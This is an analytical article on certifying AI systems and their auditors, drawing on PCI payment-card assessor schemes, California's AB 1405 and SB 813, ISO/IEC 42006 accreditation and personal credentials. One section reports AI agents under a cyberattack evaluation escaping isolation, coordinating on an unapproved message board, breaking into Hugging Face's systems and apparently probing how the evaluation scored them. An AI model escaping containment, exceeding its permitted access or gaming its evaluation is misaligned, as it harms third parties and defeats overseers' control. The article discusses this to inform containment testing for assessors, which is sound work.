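# Accredited Assessors and Validated-Product Lists as a Way to Certify AI Systems and Their Auditors

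## What the certification model is and how payment cards use it

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, an organisation or a person meets stated requirements. It exists because people often have to rely on things they cannot examine. A shop that buys payment software cannot read the code, and the bank that processes the shop's card payments cannot inspect the computers of every shop it serves. Both are called relying parties because they act on a certificate without repeating the assessment behind it, so they need a good reason to trust whoever did the assessment.

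Buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) have the same problem. A company that wants an AI system to sort job applications, for example, rarely has the access or staff to test one thoroughly. Organisations in California and Singapore are now building parts of a certification model for AI, as are committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The payment card industry has run such a model for twenty years, and it is easier to see there how the model works.

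### Who vouches for whom

In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, who both work for Germany's national accreditation body, sort assessments by who carries them out. They use terms from the ISO/IEC 17000 series, the international standards on how to show that something meets requirements. A provider can assess its own product (first party), a customer or other interested user can assess it (second party), or an independent body can (third party). They say only an accredited independent body may issue a certification.

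Accreditation gives people a reason to trust the independent body. It is a formal finding that a body is competent and impartial enough to assess or certify others. The scheme owner writes the scheme's rules, admits the assessors and usually keeps the lists. An assessor is a firm or person that examines a system against the scheme's requirements. A validated-product list is a public register of the products or components that assessors examined and the scheme accepted.

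To certify payment software, the scheme owner first writes the requirements and admits an assessor firm. An employee of that firm who has passed the scheme's exam then examines the software and reports on it. Once the scheme owner accepts the report, it adds the software to its public list, which a shop checks before buying. The shop has never met the employee, but it trusts the list because it trusts the scheme owner, which vouches for the firm and the employee, who in turn vouch for the software. If the scheme owner, the firm or the employee does poor work, the shop cannot tell from the list entry.

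In the ISO system, a separate accreditation body, which in Europe gets its authority from the government, examines the firms that certify. In the payment card scheme, the body that writes the standards also decides which assessor firms may apply them.

### The council and the card brands

That body is the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC). American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa announced it on 7 September 2006 in PCI SSC's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). Its first task was to maintain the PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the industry's existing rules for protecting card data, and it issued version 1.1 the same day. The founders wanted common technical standards and audit procedures to reduce costs and delays for merchants and suppliers. They also wanted a single approval process for assessors that all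 five brands would recognise.

The founding card brands kept enforcement for themselves, and each remained responsible for its own compliance programme, as American Banker's *New PCI Standard Council to Add Clarity, Industry Input* also reported at the time. That division of responsibility still holds. According to PCI SSC's *Founding Members*, the five founders share ownership and governance equally and build PCI DSS into their own programmes. PCI SSC's *Where do I direct questions about complying with PCI standards?* now lists six participating brands, with UnionPay added, and refers merchants to the brands for reporting rules. The council judges the assessors, but it neither enforces compliance nor defines what merchants must report (PCI SSC, 2013), so it does not decide who has to hire an assessor.

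The scheme has grown from its first standard to 15, which the council now groups into seven product families, according to PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The report also says that more than 7,000 exams were administered in 2025.

### How firms and people enter the scheme

Firms that assess merchants against PCI DSS are called Qualified Security Assessors (QSAs). The council qualifies each firm and its employees separately, under PCI SSC's *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021). A firm must show that it is a legitimate, independent and insured business with relevant experience and an internal quality process. It must also sign the council's agreement without changes, and it may work only in the regions for which it has qualified. The council publishes the names of qualified firms. If a firm's work falls short, the council can require improvements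 or revoke the firm's status.

Since a rule change in December 2017, employees have needed two professional security credentials before they begin training as assessors. According to PCI SSC's *Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) Qualification*, they then take a five-hour introductory course with an exam, followed by an in-depth course and a second exam, both in person. PCI SSC also requires every assessor employee to requalify every 12 months. Beginners can join as associates under a qualified mentor.

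The council states in its requirements that the "quality, reliability, and consistency" of a firm's work provides confidence that card data is adequately protected. Training and exams help achieve this by making it more likely that two assessors will judge alike. But an exam tests one candidate on one day, so its result does not measure how far working assessors agree.

Approved Scanning Vendors are a different type of assessor. They check a merchant's internet-facing systems from outside for known weaknesses, normally every quarter, according to *PCI validation requirements*, a datasheet from the British standards and certification company BSI. A scan covers much less than a full assessment and needs far less judgement.

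### Who gets assessed, and by whom

Every merchant that stores, processes or transmits card data must comply with PCI DSS. The way a merchant must demonstrate compliance depends mainly on how many card payments it takes in a year. The thresholds below come from Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*. Mastercard places a merchant that meets Visa's criteria for Level 1, 2 or 3 in the same level, and can move any merchant to Level 1 if it sees a risk.

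| Level | Yearly Mastercard and Maestro transactions | Yearly document | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Report on Compliance | A QSA, a certified internal assessor or, unless the law forbids it, an executive officer of the merchant |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire | The merchant; three types of questionnaire also need a QSA or internal assessor |
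| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire | The merchant |
| 4 | All others | Self-assessment questionnaire | The merchant |

The Report on Compliance is the full account of an assessment against the standard, and the Attestation of Compliance summarises it. Level 3 and Level 4 merchants do not have to validate their compliance to Mastercard, but their banks must have a programme for managing the risk that those merchants pose.

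The internal assessor in the top row is the merchant's own employee, who must take the council's training and pass its programme each year, according to the payment company Adyen's *Merchant levels*. The executive officer appears to be a recent addition to that row, because the February 2025 edition of Mastercard's *SPME Manual*, its security rules for merchants, named only the QSA and the internal assessor. Even the largest merchant can therefore complete its yearly validation for Mastercard without an outsider, which makes the result a first-party statement in the ISO vocabulary. Mastercard is stricter with the biggest service providers, the companies that handle card data for many merchants, and requires a QSA to assess them.

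Outside assessors cover an important part of the payment card system, but much of the rest is self-assessment on a standard form. People who cite payment cards as a model of independent certification tend to overlook this.

### How the result acquires force

The merchant sends its documents to its acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments. The acquirer reviews them and, under Mastercard's rules, reports the status of Level 1 and Level 2 merchants twice a year. Mastercard does not accept paperwork directly from merchants. According to Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), it accepts only the council's official forms, not the "compliance certificates" that some firms issue.

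If a merchant fails to comply or to fix a security problem, Visa may charge the merchant's bank, called the acquirer. The acquirer has to pay and may not claim that Visa imposed the charge on the merchant. According to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, Visa may waive the charge if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the merchant was out of compliance before the breach and when it happened. An earlier clean assessment does not guarantee a waiver, because the investigators check compliance again.

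Visa also waives the yearly proof of compliance for eligible merchants when at least 75% of their transactions start at chip-enabled terminals, or pass through a validated encryption solution or an approved form of tokenisation, which replaces the card number with a substitute. Mastercard's *Compliance and Validation Exemption Program* (2025) goes further and exempts qualifying merchants from complying with PCI DSS as well as from proving it. In these programmes, a product that someone else has already assessed can replace an assessment of the merchant. This saves money on a large scale, but an error in one product assessment affects every merchant that relied on the product.

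### The lists and the programmes behind them

Mastercard's manual requires merchants at the first three levels to check that any third-party payment software they use is listed as compliant on the council's website. The list they should consult has changed. According to PCI SSC's *Farewell to PA-DSS*, the original programme began as a set of best practices at Visa and became the Payment Application Data Security Standard (PA-DSS), with its own assessors and eventually a public list. The council closed the programme on 28 October 2022. PCI SSC's *Validated Payment Applications*, the page that used to hold the list, now marks the old entries as expired and acceptable only where a customer had already installed the software. Mastercard's February 2025 manual still named PA-DSS beside its successor, so anyone relying on a list has to check whether the programme behind it is still running.

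Two standards replaced the old one, each with a separate list. The Secure Software Standard applies to the software itself, and the Secure Software Lifecycle Standard applies to how the vendor develops and maintains software. Take-up was slow at first, and the council did not announce the hundredth validated product under the new framework until March 2023, in a post indexed under PCI SSC's *Coffee with the Council Podcast*. In January 2026 the council published the first major revision of the Secure Software Standard, opening it to software development kits, the packaged components that developers build into their own products. The German assessor firm usd notes in *PCI Secure Software Standard v2.0* (2026) that the emphasis has shifted from payment applications as such to the sensitive assets inside the software. Since July 2026, assessors of encryption applications have also been allowed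 to use the revised standard, under PCI SSC's *P2PE v3.2 Program Guide Update and New Secure Software v2.0 ROV Template* (2026).

The annual report's overview of programmes shows how unevenly the council has combined firms, certified individuals and lists.

| Product family | Who assesses | Individual credential | What the council lists as having passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and environment (includes PCI DSS) | Assessor firms, internal assessors, scanning vendors | Yes | Nothing; it lists assessors only |
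| Software | Assessor firms | Yes | Payment software, software vendors, development kits |
| Point-to-point encryption | Assessor firms | Yes | Applications, components, whole solutions |
| Key management (includes PIN security) | Assessor firms | Yes | PIN service providers |
| Devices | Laboratories | No | Payment devices |
| Mobile | Laboratories | No | Mobile payment solutions |
| Card production | Assessor firms | Yes | Nothing |

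Only the programmes for software and point-to-point encryption have all three parts and products on their lists. The council doesn't list merchants that comply with PCI DSS, the best-known of the standards, although Visa and Mastercard each publish a register of service providers. The council relies on laboratories to test devices and gives them dedicated training, but it has no credential for individual testers. Anyone who proposes "the PCI model" for AI should say which of these programmes they mean.

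### Three objects of certification

A certificate may cover a product, an organisation's management system or a person, and ISO has a separate standard for the certifiers of each. Much confusion comes from reading a certificate for one of these as if it covered another.

A product certificate is a claim that a specific product met a scheme's requirements when the assessor examined it. The entry for a piece of payment software on a validated-product list is an example. It does not cover requirements that the scheme left out, later versions that nobody has assessed, or how well the buyer installs the product. The passage of time is a particular problem for software certificates. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU), notes that a constantly changing product is hard to certify and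 that more detailed certifications tend to go out of date sooner.

A management system certificate covers how an organisation runs its work, including who is responsible, what staff monitor and how they correct faults. ISO/IEC 42001 sets such requirements for organisations that develop or use AI. According to Kuch and Kirmes, the certificate shows that the organisation is competent to set up and run a management system for AI. It does not show that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or secure. The payment card listing for a vendor's software lifecycle is similar, since it covers how the vendor works, while the other standard covers the finished software.

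Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless give management-system certificates unusual weight. For complex models whose behaviour nobody can predict well, such as deep neural networks, they call these certificates "the only trust anchor available". They work for an accreditation body, so readers might discount their enthusiasm a little, but the argument is serious. If there is no agreed way to test the model directly, an assessor can at least check whether the organisation monitors the conditions in which the model operates, controls some of its inputs and outputs, and limits the damage. That supports using such a certificate as indirect evidence about the model, but not treating the model itself as certified.

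Certifying a person, such as a QSA employee, means attesting that they have the stated training or experience, or have passed an exam. The certification does not cover the correctness of any report they write, their employer, or the systems they examine.

The yearly assessment of a merchant under PCI DSS fits none of these neatly. It covers an organisation, but it checks whether specific protections for card data are in place, which is more concrete than checking whether the organisation is well run. Given this, Mastercard's refusal of home-made certificates makes some sense, because the recognised forms state which assessment took place. Mastercard also rejects attestations that record only a partial assessment.

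### Reliability and validity

A certificate that covers the right object and comes from an honest assessor can still mislead if the assessment has low inter-assessor reliability or low validity. Inter-assessor reliability is the degree to which different assessors reach the same result on the same system and evidence. Validity is the degree to which an assessment measures the property that the certificate claims.

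The payment card standard forbids merchants from keeping sensitive authentication data, such as the security code printed on the card, after a payment has gone through. Suppose a shop's written policy follows this rule, but its server has been copying the codes into an error log for a year. If ten assessors each read the policy, interview the manager and pass the shop, their verdicts are perfectly reliable because they all agree, but have no validity on this point because they are all wrong. If five of them also search the logs and fail the shop, validity improves because half of the verdicts are now correct, but reliability falls because the result depends on which assessor visits. The shop's bank can rely on a certificate as evidence of compliance with this rule only if all ten assessors search the logs and know what to look for.

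Agreement between assessors is weak evidence that they are right, because they can all miss the same problem. Disagreement is more informative. When two assessors give opposite verdicts on the same system against the same requirement, either at least one of them is wrong or the requirement is too vague to have a right answer. A relying party who sees only the certificate cannot tell which has happened.

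Even a mature scheme can let two competent assessors examine the same merchant against different sets of requirements and both report compliance. For years the council told merchants to work out with their QSA whether the eligibility criteria for the short questionnaires could narrow a full assessment. Many merchants and assessors used that answer to cut the number of requirements that applied, according to *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria* by GuidePoint Security, a firm that advises on the standard. The council changed the answer on 31 August 2026, almost twenty years after its founding.

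The gap is wider for AI because often nobody has settled what to measure. Kuch and Kirmes want accepted measurands (defined quantities that a test measures) for properties such as dataset bias and model robustness, along with agreed thresholds and standard procedures. Without these, one assessor may call a model robust after a test that another would not have run. They think the general procedures for certification are largely ready and don't need rewriting for AI. If they are right, a new scheme that copies only the firms, exams and lists will still have to work out what assessors do within those procedures, which is the harder part.

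The payment card council (PCI SSC) has done only limited work on AI. It has published principles for using AI in payment environments and guidance on using AI in assessments, and in its *Request for Comments Draft PCI Secure SLC Standard v2.0* it asks software vendors to account for AI among their development tools. None of its current lists certifies an AI system as such. Whether the model can be extended to do so depends on whether it can certify AI systems in a way that a relying party should believe, and whether it can certify the people and firms who audit them.

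## How a firm qualifies to assess AI systems

The payment card council checks a firm's experience, insurance and independence before it lets the firm assess a merchant. No organization does this for AI as a whole. Depending on the work, a firm that wants to assess AI systems may have to join a government register, apply to a government agency for a higher status, or seek accreditation to certify how companies manage their AI. These routes require different evidence and permit different work, so anyone relying on a "registered" or "accredited" assessor needs to find out who granted the status and what it covers.

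California was the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both programmes.

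### Registering as an AI auditor

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The law's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An auditor who checks whether a developer did so would probably have to register. A firm hired by the same developer to test how well a new model can break into computers probably would not, unless state law required that test.

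A registrant files its business name, its contact details, a list of the California laws under which it audits, and any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds. It also describes its services in 500 words or fewer. The most informative item is its standard operating procedure, which must refer to the standards the firm applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. The agency publishes the filing, but the firm may black out trade secrets in the procedure.

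Several rules protect the auditor's independence:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such an interest.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
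- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The legislature dropped that waiting period, so the final law lets an individual auditor start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to please the client during the audit, even without mentioning a job to anyone.

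The law also requires the audit report to include the results and the limitations of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. Those limitations would be very useful to a relying party, but the auditor owes the report only to the client, so a buyer who wants to read it has to ask the client.

### Why a filing is not a test of competence

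Two consultants who have never tested a language model could register as a firm. They would give the firm's name, list the laws they intend to work under and write a procedure that cites a few published standards. They could leave the line for accreditations empty, because the law requires a firm to list only those it holds. They would not have to pass an exam, submit a sample report or show an official how they work, and neither would need a personal credential.

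The law requires a registered auditor to assign people who together have the knowledge and skills for the audit, but in practice the firm decides whether its team is good enough. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of a violation, and it can remove a firm from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The check on competence therefore depends on someone noticing and reporting bad work. The client is best placed to notice, but has little reason to complain after receiving a clean report. The law partly makes up for this by forbidding auditors to silence or punish employees who report them.

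Licensed accountants can instead meet the competence and independence rules by complying with their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has violated the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy. An accountant's licence does not show that its holder can tell whether someone tested an AI model properly, although the profession's standards require competence and accountants have long experience of gathering evidence and staying independent of a paying client.

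The agency must state on its website that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement, but auditors must display their registration numbers in all advertising for covered audits. A buyer is much more likely to see the advertisement than the disclaimer, and could easily mistake an official number for a sign of quality.

Registration still has some value. It gives the public a place to report misconduct and makes each firm publicly commit to a description of its methods. A careful buyer can compare the descriptions from firms that claim to test for the same thing. The agency can also adopt further standards on competence, so it could close much of this gap without a new law.

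Checking competence would cost money, and the law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. In August 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier, less demanding version of the programme would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 firms registered and their fees had to cover that whole estimate, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small group of specialists.

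### Designation as an independent verification organisation

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a firm applying for designation must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, with enough documentation for the agency to verify its claims. The agency then decides whether to designate the firm, using criteria it has yet to write. It must at least consider whether the firm can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, engages people with sufficient technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. A designated firm may accept payment from those companies at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result of the assessment.

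These requirements are broad categories more than specific tests. "Sufficient technical expertise", for example, could mean a degree, a list of past projects or a demonstration on a real model, and the strength of the designation depends heavily on which the agency chooses. SB 813 directs the agency to draw on existing standards and to convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how to test these models, but their employers are likely to be among the companies that IVOs assess. Including competitors makes it harder for any one company to shape the criteria in its own favor, though it would not stop them from agreeing on criteria that suit them all.

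The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misrepresentation in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. The report does not have to include how many systems the IVO assessed, how many failed or how often a later incident contradicted its findings. Without these figures, the agency would struggle to notice an IVO that passes systems that should fail.

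An IVO faces a harder entry test than a registered auditor, but SB 813 does not reserve any type of audit for IVOs or require developers to hire one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, described IVOs as "effectively super-auditors" that could assess whether a system goes beyond minimum legal compliance. For now, the designation mainly gives a firm a way to distinguish itself from the two consultants on the register.

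### What an audit is worth in court

The bill originally offered developers a far larger reward. In the version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a developer would have received civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified the model. Wrongly certifying a model would have protected its developer and left the people harmed without a claim.

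The enacted law provides only that an audit performed to a standard identified under it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Mondaq's analysis finds the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause covers the fact that an audit was performed, whatever it found, and does not specify which side it helps. A developer might cite an audit as evidence of care, while an injured person might use it to show that the developer knew about a weakness and released the model anyway. Because the benefit is modest and uncertain, it gives developers less reason to seek a lenient assessor than immunity would have.

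SB 813 also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, for instance by accepting audits that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq's analysis gives work under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, as a possible example, but notes that a company would still need to analyse the gaps. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may not test the model whose risks an IVO is supposed to assess.

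### From a voluntary status to a licence

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency now has until 1 May 2027, instead of 1 January 2028, to publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for key work on the register, while Mondaq's analysis gives 1 May 2027 for the register in one passage and 1 December in another. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in January 2029, so registered and unregistered firms will be able to sell the same service for about a year.

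The order also asked the agency and a group of outside experts whether California should go further, for example by basing IVOs inside developers' laboratories or having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers must file. The order did not itself impose such duties on developers, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", appeared in November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for large developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and carry out continuing assessments. They would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators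 unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency.

Under SB 813, a firm without IVO designation can still audit, and developers don't have to use IVOs. The proposal would require developers to undergo an IVO's tests and let the state revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts also want the state to consider assigning assessors itself, which would affect who chooses and pays them. None of this is binding yet, because California's legislators would have to pass it, and they can propose new bills from 7 December 2026.

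Admitting an incompetent firm also does more harm when the firm is licensed to do compulsory work. If the agency designates an incompetent IVO today, developers can go elsewhere and buyers can disregard its reports, but if the state licensed the same firm to perform legally required tests, its reports would count as compliance. The criteria due in May 2027 may later be used for licensing, so there is a strong case for writing them with that use in mind.

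### The dispute over whether it is too early

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, raised concerns about the original AB 1405, arguing that the AI auditing industry is still developing and that audits are expensive (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*, 2025). The first concern has some merit, because an official register can make an occupation look more established than it is, and AB 1405 itself requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist.

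But the industry's immaturity is also a reason to find out who is in it. People already sell AI audits, and buyers have few ways to tell which firms are capable. An early register that asked firms for disclosure but promised nothing about their quality would suit such a field fairly well. The objection is stronger against a licence, because the state would have to define competence before practitioners agree on what it is. Neither law forces a developer to pay for an audit, although the cost would become much harder to avoid if the November recommendations became law.

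Supporters argue that developers should not be the only ones to judge their own safety measures. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues that independent evaluation will help keep AI "safe and beneficial" and that California must act because Washington will not, according to his office. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the goal as an independent way to find out whether safeguards perform as intended. This is a good argument for outside assessment, but it does not show that the agency can identify competent assessors. The laws leave most of that task to criteria and regulations that nobody has written.

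Technology trade associations opposed SB 813 while it was in the legislature. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose models IVOs would most likely assess, endorsed both bills, according to an Axios report republished in Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Their support may reflect a sincere wish for outside checks, but the scheme is also easy to support because it is voluntary and might help in court.

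### Illinois requires the audit first

Illinois instead started by creating a duty to be audited. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Developers must put their own safety frameworks into practice, and the auditor reports on whether they do.

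An auditor can do much of this by comparing what a developer promised with what it did. If a framework commits the developer to run a certain test before each release, the auditor asks for the test records and checks their dates. This is close to ordinary auditing, and many existing firms could learn to do it. But a developer with a weak framework can still receive a good report by following it.

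A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, which is harder than checking records. According to Axios, Anthropic has backed the bill and OpenAI has backed a narrower version. An auditor competent to check records in Illinois might not be able to evaluate models in Massachusetts. Any scheme that admits firms under the single title of "AI auditor" has this problem, because the title covers two kinds of work that need different skills.

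### Accreditation to certify management systems

Accreditation is the most thorough check of a firm, but in AI it has so far been used mainly for audits of organisations. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and adds requirements specific to AI.

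A certifier must first work out what knowledge its staff need, including knowledge of AI, and show that the people it assigns have it. This applies to the audit team, to whoever judges whether the certifier can take on a given client, and to whoever makes the final decision. Under the general standard, the people who carried out the audit cannot decide whether to grant the certificate. This gives someone else a chance to catch a weak audit, although that person mostly sees what the audit team chose to write down.

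The impartiality rules bar a certifier from advising a client on how to build its management system and then certifying the result. AB 1405's ban on evaluating one's own work serves the same purpose. The standard also has rules for calculating audit time, which neither California law addresses. If one certifier quotes six days for an audit and another quotes two, the second is cheaper and will probably find less. The audit-time rules limit this kind of competition if the accreditation body checks the calculations.

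In the United Kingdom that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Its staff review a certifier's procedures and records, and they also witness assessments by accompanying the certifier's auditors on a real audit. This can reveal problems that written procedures don't show, such as an auditor who accepts a vague answer or never asks to see the logs. However, an accreditation body can attend only a small share of audits, and people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. Even so, a witnessed audit provides direct evidence of how a firm works, which California does not collect for its register.

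The accreditation permits a firm to issue accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover a company's management system but not its models. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system from a certified company knows something useful about the company, but not how often the system misses a tumour. Accrediting firms to test AI systems would address that gap, and Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme is aimed at such firms.

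| Route | What the firm must show | Who checks | What the status permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration in California (AB 1405) | Business details, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure | The agency publishes the filing and may investigate reports of violations | Covered AI audits, which only registered firms may sell from 2029 |
| Designation in California (SB 813) | Qualifications, methods and independence, against criteria due in May 2027 | The agency, before designation | Use of the IVO title; the law reserves no audits for IVOs |
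| Proposed licence in California (November 2026) | Independence and technical expertise | The state, which could revoke the licence | Compulsory testing of frontier models |
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | Competence, impartiality and adequate audit time | An accreditation body such as UKAS, partly by watching audits | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates |

### What testing a model adds to auditing

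A firm that tests a model has to produce its evidence by experiment, and a badly designed experiment can give a falsely reassuring result. An ordinary auditor collects evidence that already exists, deciding which records to sample, interviewing staff and comparing the answers with the requirements.

If a model can break into a certain type of server in 6% of attempts, a tester who tries once has a 94% chance of seeing it fail, while a tester who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Both could truthfully report that they tested the model, so a reader would need to know the number of attempts to judge how much to trust either report. The choice of tools can matter as much, since a model that can run commands and read the error messages may succeed where the same model in a chat window fails.

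So an assessor of models needs to know how to design experiments and interpret results that vary by chance. It also needs enough access to test the system that customers will use, and enough skill to bring out what the model can do. These requirements would matter even more under the November recommendations, because IVOs would have to convert the state's standards into test procedures themselves, which includes defining the measurands that Kuch and Kirmes say are missing. An entry exam could test these skills fairly directly by giving every applicant the same model and asking for a test plan, a result and a statement of the result's uncertainty.

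A firm also needs money to assess AI systems competently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used credits paid for by OpenAI when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, cost $400,000. A small firm may have the right people and still be unable to repeat a large test unless the developer pays for it. SB 813 requires the agency to consider an applicant's staff and independence, but the criteria should also include the applicant's ability to pay for adequate testing.

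### Keeping the model inside the test

The attack that METR investigated shows another skill that an auditor of documents does not need. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

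Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI is an experienced developer and had full control of the test, yet it failed to contain its agents. An outside assessor would usually know the model less well and might have weaker security. It might also run the test on its own computers, where the developer cannot see what is happening.

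Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents like this one, in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A test for dangerous abilities deliberately gives a model the chance to use them, so the better a tester is at bringing out those abilities, the more harm an escape can do. A firm could therefore be excellent at measuring a model's abilities and still be unfit to run the test because it can't contain the model.

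California's laws barely address containment. SB 813 lists lapses in cybersecurity among the grounds for suspending an IVO, so the agency would consider them after something had gone wrong. Neither the minimum criteria for designation nor the list of documents that a registered auditor files mentions containment. The agency can add it to the criteria it publishes in May 2027.

The agency could test applicants' security with a proficiency test, since a written security policy would be weak proof for the same reason that a written audit procedure is. Every applicant would face the same prepared case, and the examiner would know the right answer. The applicant would set up an isolated environment and run an agent in it. The examiner would have left one way out, perhaps through the server from which the agent downloads software, leading to a decoy system that the examiner owns, so a failure would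 harm nobody. A good applicant would find the opening and close it. If an applicant missed it, the examiner could still observe whether the applicant noticed the unexpected traffic, how quickly it stopped the agent and whether it could work out afterwards what the agent had done.

The exercise should include the telephone calls that would follow an agent's escape. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and the governor's order raised the question of whether the definition of such incidents should cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model. An outside firm running the test may be the first to see that an agent has escaped, but the developer is legally required to report it and may be the only one able to shut the model down. Before the test, the firm and the developer need to agree who will stop the agent, who will warn the owner of the system it has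 entered and who will inform the state.

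## Certified individuals and the IEEE scheme built on them

A firm can pass every check on its organisation and still send someone who lacks the competence to examine a particular system. Personal credentials give a buyer some evidence about that person. The main international standard for them, ISO/IEC 17024, sets requirements for bodies that certify people. ISO (2026) describes certification of persons as one way to provide assurance that someone meets the competence requirements of a particular scheme. Because those requirements depend on the scheme, two "certified AI auditors" may have demonstrated quite different skills and knowledge.

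### How a certifier makes a credential

The certifier begins with a job analysis. It asks people who do the job which tasks they perform, how often, and what goes wrong when the tasks are done badly, then works out what knowledge and skill each task needs. An AI auditor's tasks might include choosing which records to sample, reading the results of a bias test and deciding whether a fault is serious enough to withhold a certificate. The analysis determines what the exam covers, so any task left out of the analysis is also left out of the exam. A job analysis done in 2020 would probably have left out stopping an AI agent that escapes from a test.

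Entry requirements, such as a degree or a period of relevant work, partly stand in for abilities that are hard to test. But someone can spend five years in a job without becoming good at it.

The standard applies to many occupations, so the certifier has to set and justify its own pass mark. In the Angoff method, a common approach, a panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent, estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly, and adds up the chances to get the pass mark. If the panel's estimates for a five-question test are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 3.5 and a candidate needs four correct answers. This method bases the pass mark on the job, but a panel with a different idea of "just competent" would set a different mark.

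Luck also affects who passes. Suppose an exam has 60 questions and a pass mark of 42, or 70%, and a candidate could answer 65% of the questions the certifier might ask. If the questions are independent, that candidate passes about one time in four. With one retake on fresh questions, the chance rises to about 44%. An exam of 240 questions with the same 70% pass mark would cut the chance of passing on one attempt to about 6%, but would take much longer to sit. To judge how demanding a credential is, a buyer should therefore ask about the exam's length and retake rules as well as its pass mark.

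A certificate normally lasts for a fixed period, after which the holder has to show continuing competence, for example through another exam or a record of work and training. The certifier must handle complaints and appeals, and can suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires.

### What changed in 2026

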